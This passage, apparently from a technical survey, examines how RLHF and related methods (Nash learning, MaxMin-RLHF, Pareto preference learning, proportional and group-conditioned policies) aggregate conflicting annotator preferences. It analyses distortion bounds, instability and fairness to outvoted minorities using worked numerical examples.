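which is 1.3 at η = 2, 5.0 at η = 10 and about η/2 beyond that. The argument still works if both policies have to stay within a fixed distance of the reference model.

Standard reward learning has weaker guarantees. Its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most about η²/4, when there is no limit on distance from the reference. Adding a limit can make the distortion grow exponentially with η. If developers choose which pairs to compare in certain correlated ways, the distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed η.

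The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the training comparisons and the reference model. Suppose η = 10 and nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C wins almost every comparison, but because of this minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If C appears often enough in the training comparisons, B gets a higher reward than A. Suppose also that the reference model produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. A policy that has to stay close to the reference model can't switch to C, so it switches to B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's.

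This happens only if C appears about 21,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons but almost never in the reference model's output. Such a mismatch is less likely when developers sample candidates from the model they are training, as they often do. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two distributions match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle.

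The results also assume unlimited comparisons, the same sharpness for everyone, and a policy that can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. The assumption of one comparison per person is closer to practice. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of chatbot comparisons with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. More votes per person would not necessarily help, because Gölz and colleagues show that the limit of η/2 still applies to any method that rarely selects a response that loses every majority contest. Nash learning and standard reward learning are both such methods.

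Under some voting rules, distortion can grow without limit as the number of responses increases. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, under similar assumptions, PluralityVeto's distortion grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Unstable answers and outvoted minorities

A mixed policy can give the same user different advice on different days. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, someone who asks about the father's loan gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite equally often. Random answers may be acceptable when a user asks what to cook, but they are harder to defend when a user needs consistent advice about money.

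The mixture can also depend on tiny differences in the vote. If all three majorities in a cycle are 51%, each response has a probability of 1/3. Raising A's share against B to 53% increases C's probability to 60%. Telling a 51% majority from an even split takes about 10,000 votes on that pair, far more than developers collect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small changes in the mix of user groups can have a similar effect, even when the majority still prefers the same response in every pair.

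Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of their method. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle with majorities of about two-thirds. Making one type slightly rarer barely changes the Nash policy, but the policy that maximises a fitted reward switches completely from one response to another. The Nash policy changes smoothly when the majorities are large but abruptly when they are narrow.

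A preference model removes one source of instability. In principle, its prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often C appears in the training data, unlike the ranking from a fitted reward. Exact copies of a response don't affect the maximal lottery either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. If annotators slightly prefer a paraphrase of the Condorcet winner to the original, all the probability moves to the paraphrase.

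To protect against errors in the preference model, Ahmed and colleagues let the opponent both choose the rival policy and alter the model's predictions, up to a fixed limit. The trained policy must then do well under every preference model close to the estimated one. Solving this game exactly is computationally hard, so they solve an approximation with four players, one of which controls the penalty for each alteration.

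The first test used 60 artificial cycles, each with one narrow majority and two large ones. Allowing for errors raised the worst-case win rate by about three percentage points over an ordinary Nash policy, which was 96% of the possible improvement. Policies trained to withstand large errors did worse than the ordinary one when the errors were small. The cycles were more extreme than any group of annotators with consistent rankings could produce, because the three majority shares always added up to more than two.

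Ahmed and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts. Three AI judges that were not used in training compared its summaries with those of a model trained by Nash-MD. They preferred the robust model's summaries on 58% to 73% of prompts in five of six tests, and on 49% in the other. This suggests that the method can still work when the judges change, but not necessarily when it serves a different group of people.

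Robust training doesn't address what happens to people who are consistently outvoted. When a majority has a clear favourite, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that response, even if the majority is only 51%. In the 60/40 electorate, that response is A, which is worse for the 40% than the response a fitted reward would choose, since they rank B first and A last. With the penalty, they get B some of the time, but only because the policy has to stay close to a reference model that already produced it. The distortion guarantee doesn't help them either, because it concerns average utility and would allow the same people to lose on every prompt.

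## Treating groups of annotators as separate objectives

A developer who knows which annotators think alike can fit a separate reward to each group's comparisons and treat each reward as an objective. The methods for tracing a Pareto front still work. But lowering one of these rewards disadvantages a particular group of people, so the developer has to be able to defend the rule for combining the objectives as fair.

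### Average, product or worst-off

Take the earlier choice between response X, which everyone values at 2, and response Y, which half the population values at 3 and the other half at 1. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of rules that covers the usual ways of choosing between them. For two equal groups that value a response at a and b, the combined score is

(½aᵖ + ½bᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

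At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the square root of the product of the two values, and as p falls towards −∞, it approaches the lower value, which the max-min rule maximizes. The last column shows the value the first half would have to give Y for Y to match X, with the other half still at 1.

| Rule | X | Y | Value needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
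| Product (p → 0) | 2 | 1.73 | 4 |
| p = −1 | 2 | 1.5 | None is enough |
| Max-min (p → −∞) | 2 | 1 | None is enough |

All of these rules except the average again depend on zero points, which can't be learned from comparisons. If the second half valued both responses one point higher, the responses would tie under every rule in the table. Xiong and Singh fix the zero points by assuming that every reward has the same average under a known base policy. Applying this assumption to groups treats every group as equally satisfied with the base model, which hides any advantage one group already had.

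The choice matters most when groups differ in size. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers two types of people with completely different preferences, in proportions of 99% and 1%. Maximising average welfare means following only the majority's preferences. The paper's alternative requires that every type gain something from using the system, which usually lowers the average. A developer can also postpone the choice. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes building a portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal across a wide range of rules, so that people can compare actual policies before committing to one.

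### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the max-min rule in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a majority that prefers one response 30% of the time, and 20% belong to a minority that prefers it 90% of the time. The pooled share is 42%, which is 12 percentage points from the majority's share and 48 from the minority's. They use a group's distance from the pooled preference to derive a lower bound on how much reward the group loses under the single-reward policy, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

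The proof assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in shared features, and one group whose preferences are clearly the most distant from the rest. It also assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled shares exactly, which Condorcet cycles can make impossible. The basic conclusion holds without that last assumption, because with the usual penalty each group's reward has exactly one best policy, so no shared policy can be best for two groups that want different things. This includes the policy that MaxMin-RLHF trains. The theorem therefore shows that when groups want different things, a shared policy leaves at least one of them worse off than its own best policy would. It doesn't show that max-min is the right way to distribute that loss among groups.

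To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues need to know who made each comparison, but not which group that person belongs to. They start with several reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model under which their recorded choices are most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

Suppose one group's model gives a person's four choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and another group's model gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The products are about 0.24 and 0.04, so the person joins the first group. The developer has to set the number of groups in advance.

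Policy training then computes each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. Each average covers all prompts, so a group's reward can be low on every question about religion if it is high enough on other questions.

The first experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated annotators, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The compromise was easy because neither group cared much about the quality the other wanted.

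The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate the preferences of three pairs of groups. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model trained on the first pair picked the majority's preferred response 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The team then trained policies from Tulu 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

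| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The second group gains about four points over the single reward in the middle row, which is the fairer comparison because the clustering experiments used equal numbers of people from each group. It gains almost 12 points over the most lopsided single reward. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Most of the minority's 12-point improvement could therefore come from balancing the data, which developers can do without a max-min rule once they know the groups.

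### When a tiny group decides

The usual objection to max-min is that it can give a very small group control over everyone's answers. Suppose 99% of people value response X at 9 and response Y at 3, and the remaining 1% value X at 2 and Y at 2.1. Max-min chooses Y, so almost everyone loses six points so that a few people can gain 0.1. A group that dislikes everything has even more power, because it stays worst off whatever the policy does. A group can also get this power merely because its reward model has a low zero point.

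Defenders can reply that when groups' scores overlap, a group loses its influence as soon as another becomes worse off. The scores never overlap in this example, so a better reply is to switch to the Chebyshev rule and measure each group's shortfall from the best it could get. The 1% could get 2.1 at best, so X leaves them 0.1 short, while Y leaves the majority six short. The Chebyshev rule therefore chooses X, as does the product rule.

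Another option is to guarantee each group a minimum reward and maximise the average reward subject to that constraint. Developers could also exclude extreme views, as they can with an ensemble, but someone then has to decide which minorities are extreme.

### Every comparison as an objective

Clustering fails if the developer guesses the wrong number of groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid this guess with Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, which treats every comparison as a separate objective. A reward function passes a comparison if it ranks the two responses as the annotator did.

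The method starts with a random population of reward functions and filters them by lexicase selection. It goes through the comparisons in random order and discards every reward function that fails the current comparison, unless all the remaining functions fail it. It stops when one function is left. If several are left after the last comparison, it picks one at random. It repeats this with a new random order each time until it has filled the next population. It then adds a little random noise to each function and repeats the selection.

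In the electorate where 60% rank the loan responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, let the three candidate reward functions rank them ABC, BAC and BCA. If a shuffle begins with "B over C" and then "C over A", all three candidates satisfy the first comparison but only BCA satisfies the second, so the selection ends with the minority's ranking. A shuffle that begins with "A over B" immediately selects ABC, the majority's ranking.

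A third shuffle might begin with "B over A", from the minority, and then "A over C", from the majority. This selects BAC, a ranking that nobody holds. If the data contain many comparisons and cover the pairs A–B and A–C equally often, one round selects ABC 48% of the time, BCA 28% and BAC 24%. The method still selects the minority's ranking in some rounds, but it also combines different people's votes because it doesn't use annotators' identities.

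Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons. They argue that any policy that dominated it would have to serve the group at least as well. The result also requires each group to have judged the pairs on which groups disagree. If the majority had compared only A with B, and the minority only A with C, the data would be "A over B" and "C over A". The ranking CAB agrees with both comparisons, so it dominates both groups' own rankings, even though everyone prefers B to C. With noise, each mistaken comparison also becomes an objective, and a reward function can be Pareto-optimal because it agrees with a mistake.

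The method did well in experiments with known groups. In a simulation with two groups, it recovered both reward functions, while a Bayesian alternative recovered only one. In a grid world where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door, the method found a policy for each group. On simulated robot tasks, it found policies for people who wanted speed and for people who wanted gentle movements, as well as compromises between the two.

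The language-model experiment repeated the earlier test of whether reward models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels score unsafe responses above safe ones. The method replaced the ordinary reward model's last layer with 100 selected versions of that layer, which took under an hour on one GPU.

| Reward model | Scored the unsafe response higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
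| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pareto method, average score | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto method, 10% quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical distribution, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging the 100 scores. But all 100 versions take weighted sums of the same features, so their average is also a weighted sum of those features, which is an ordinary scalar reward. That part of the gain therefore comes from finding a more cautious single reward. The test also doesn't show whether people who wanted helpfulness and people who wanted harmlessness each got a reward function that suited them.

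### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose proportional representation in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first, and want the policy to give that response with probability close to the group's share of the population. Picking a random annotator and giving their favourite response would match the shares exactly, but pairwise votes alone aren't enough to do this, because populations with different favourites can produce the same votes.

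The votes do set a limit on each group's size. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than the response's worst vote share:

u(y) = the minimum over all rivals z of P(y ≻ z).

The policy gives each response with probability proportional to u. In the 60/40 electorate, A gets 60% against both rivals, so u(A) = 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so u(B) = 0.4. C gets 0% against B, so u(C) = 0. The policy therefore gives A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and never gives C, which matches the group sizes exactly.

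The match is worse when half the annotators rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pair then splits evenly, so each response gets one-third, although nobody ranks B first. The fair share for A and C is one-half each, so they get only two-thirds of it. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M candidate responses, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population, so the best possible guarantee weakens as candidates are added.

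The rule also limits how much a group can gain by lying. Under Borda's rule, A's supporters could gain by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If they all did so under this rule, u(C) would rise to 0.4 and A's probability would fall from 60% to 43%. A group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, since a policy that always chooses the Condorcet winner leaves other groups no share. Kim and colleagues offer a parameter that shifts the policy gradually from one to the other. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the proportional policy beat a random choice of film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for a fitted reward and 77% for Nash learning. But it chose every group's favourite at least 49% as often as the group's share required, while the other two methods gave some groups' favourites zero probability.

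Representation was much weaker with a language model. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share, though direct preference optimisation gave it almost nothing. On ordinary prompts with simulated groups, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under direct preference optimisation, when groups differed in the expertise they wanted. When they differed in preferred style, it got 50% compared with 38%. GPT-4.1 both supplied the votes and classified the answers.

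### Meeting several groups' requirements

Xiong and Singh let groups differ in the rule for combining scores as well as in the weights. All groups share the same scores for each criterion, but each has its own weights, its own value of p and a threshold that its combined score must reach. The aim, which they call consensus, is a policy whose average scores satisfy every group or come as close as possible.

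Their algorithm reduces this to a series of weighted sums. Suppose one group requires a score of at least 4 for protecting the user's savings, and another requires at least 4 for helping the father. A policy that averages 8 for savings and 2 for helping the father, or (8, 2), fails the second group. The nearest acceptable point is (8, 4), which differs only in the score for helping the father, so the next round trains with all the weight on that score and reaches (0, 10). Using each of the two policies half the time averages (4, 6), which satisfies both groups. If a separate model already exists for each criterion, the system can combine their predictions in each round with almost no further training. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had already studied non-linear rules for combining several parties' rewards, but Xiong and Singh point out that its approach requires retraining whenever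 the rule changes.

They tested consensus on Llama 2 with two artificial groups. Their method came closer to the joint target than a version of max-min training for three of five weightings of harmlessness and humour, and for four of five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. In the second test, though, one group required only that neither score be negative, which the other group's target already included. The test therefore effectively had one group, and the results are almost identical to the method's single-group results.

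### Different policies for different groups

If the system knows something about each user, it doesn't have to give everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth study this for overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). One user may be a parent, over 50 and a remote worker, and those groups may favour different responses. A separate policy for every combination of K groups could require 2ᴷ policies, most of them with little data to train on.

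For each group, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over responses and a weight. When a user arrives, it mixes the distributions of all the groups that user belongs to. During training, it shows the user one response from this mixture and another chosen at random, then uses the user's answer to update all of those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds.

With enough comparisons, no group noticeably prefers any fixed policy to this one. Nash learning's guarantee on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility, then holds for every group at once. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

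Another way to answer the objection to max-min is to judge each group against the best fixed policy for that group. Brodkey and colleagues contrast this approach with an earlier method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. Under that method, a group whose loss is below the largest can still be far from the best it could achieve.

They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. The six overlapping groups were everyone and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

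| Policy | Human coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group gets about 78% of the utility its own best fixed policy would deliver, and 1.08 means about 93%. Learning from everyone together served at least one group worse than handing out coffees at random, but the group-conditioned policy was only slightly better than random choice. Brodkey and colleagues also picked the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes. The second column is from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. In both tests the policy chooses among a few fixed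 options, so the results don't show how the method would work for a model that writes its own responses.

### Who the groups are

How a developer groups annotators can determine which response wins. Suppose half of the annotators value one response at 5 and half value it at 1, while all of them value another at 2. If the developer treats them as one group, the first response wins with an average of 3. If the developer splits them by how they value the first response, max-min chooses the second, because the worse-off half gets only 1 from the first.

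Groups defined by age or nationality are easy to name and audit, but they may be poor predictors of what a person wants, since values varied widely within every country in the five-country survey. Groups found by clustering fit the votes better, but may have no obvious identity and nobody to speak for them. Neither kind can include people whom the developer never asked. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalise from a small sample of annotators to a much broader population, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors applies an aggregation rule that society never chose. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues for correcting this when designing the objective, because changes made after deployment only treat the symptoms.

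Each group's reward is a scalar fitted to its members' pooled votes, so it can still favour bland responses or overrule a majority of the group. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found little research on representing disagreement within a single group. Brodkey and colleagues' stronger guarantee depends on group members largely agreeing, and their general guarantee allows large losses when members don't.

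Members of smaller groups would agree more, but each group would supply less data. The error in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee depends on how many comparisons come from the group, so achieving the same error for a group with 1% of the population requires a total dataset 50 times as large as for a group with half of it. With four options and six groups, their formula requires nearly 200,000 comparisons from each group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed policy beats the learned one by more than 55% to 45%. The coffee study trained on about 3,000 people in total, so the guarantee doesn't explain its good results. Scarce data is a greater problem with max-min, because a small group's badly estimated reward can look like the lowest and dominate training.

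Developers can direct the annotation budget towards groups that need it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that choosing comparisons to maximise average benefit can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget could meet everyone's, and that suitable welfare weights can fix this. Groups may also be unwilling to share their data. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each group trains its own small preference model locally and sends only the model's scores to the server, which combines them.

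### What each group gets to see

A policy that fits each group perfectly may also narrow what its members see. In the 60/40 electorate, the methods give very different results when there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

| Policy | The 60% see | The 40% see | People who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | B | B | 40% |
| Nash learning | A | A | 60% |
| Proportional | A or B | A or B | 52% on average |
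| Group-conditioned | A | B | 100% |

The group-conditioned policy satisfies everyone, but no one sees the other group's answer. This is harmless if the groups differ over the length of a summary. It matters more if they differ over religion or politics, where Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues warn that catering to groups could reinforce existing prejudices. A shared policy doesn't necessarily show people more answers, since under Nash learning everyone sees only A. Only the proportional policy shows both answers to both groups, which means often giving people the one they like less.

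People can also get stuck with a group label that doesn't fit them. Someone placed with the 60% who would prefer B never sees B, so they can't choose it. Occasionally offering a response from outside the group's policy would reveal such people, but those whom the label fits would sometimes get a worse answer.
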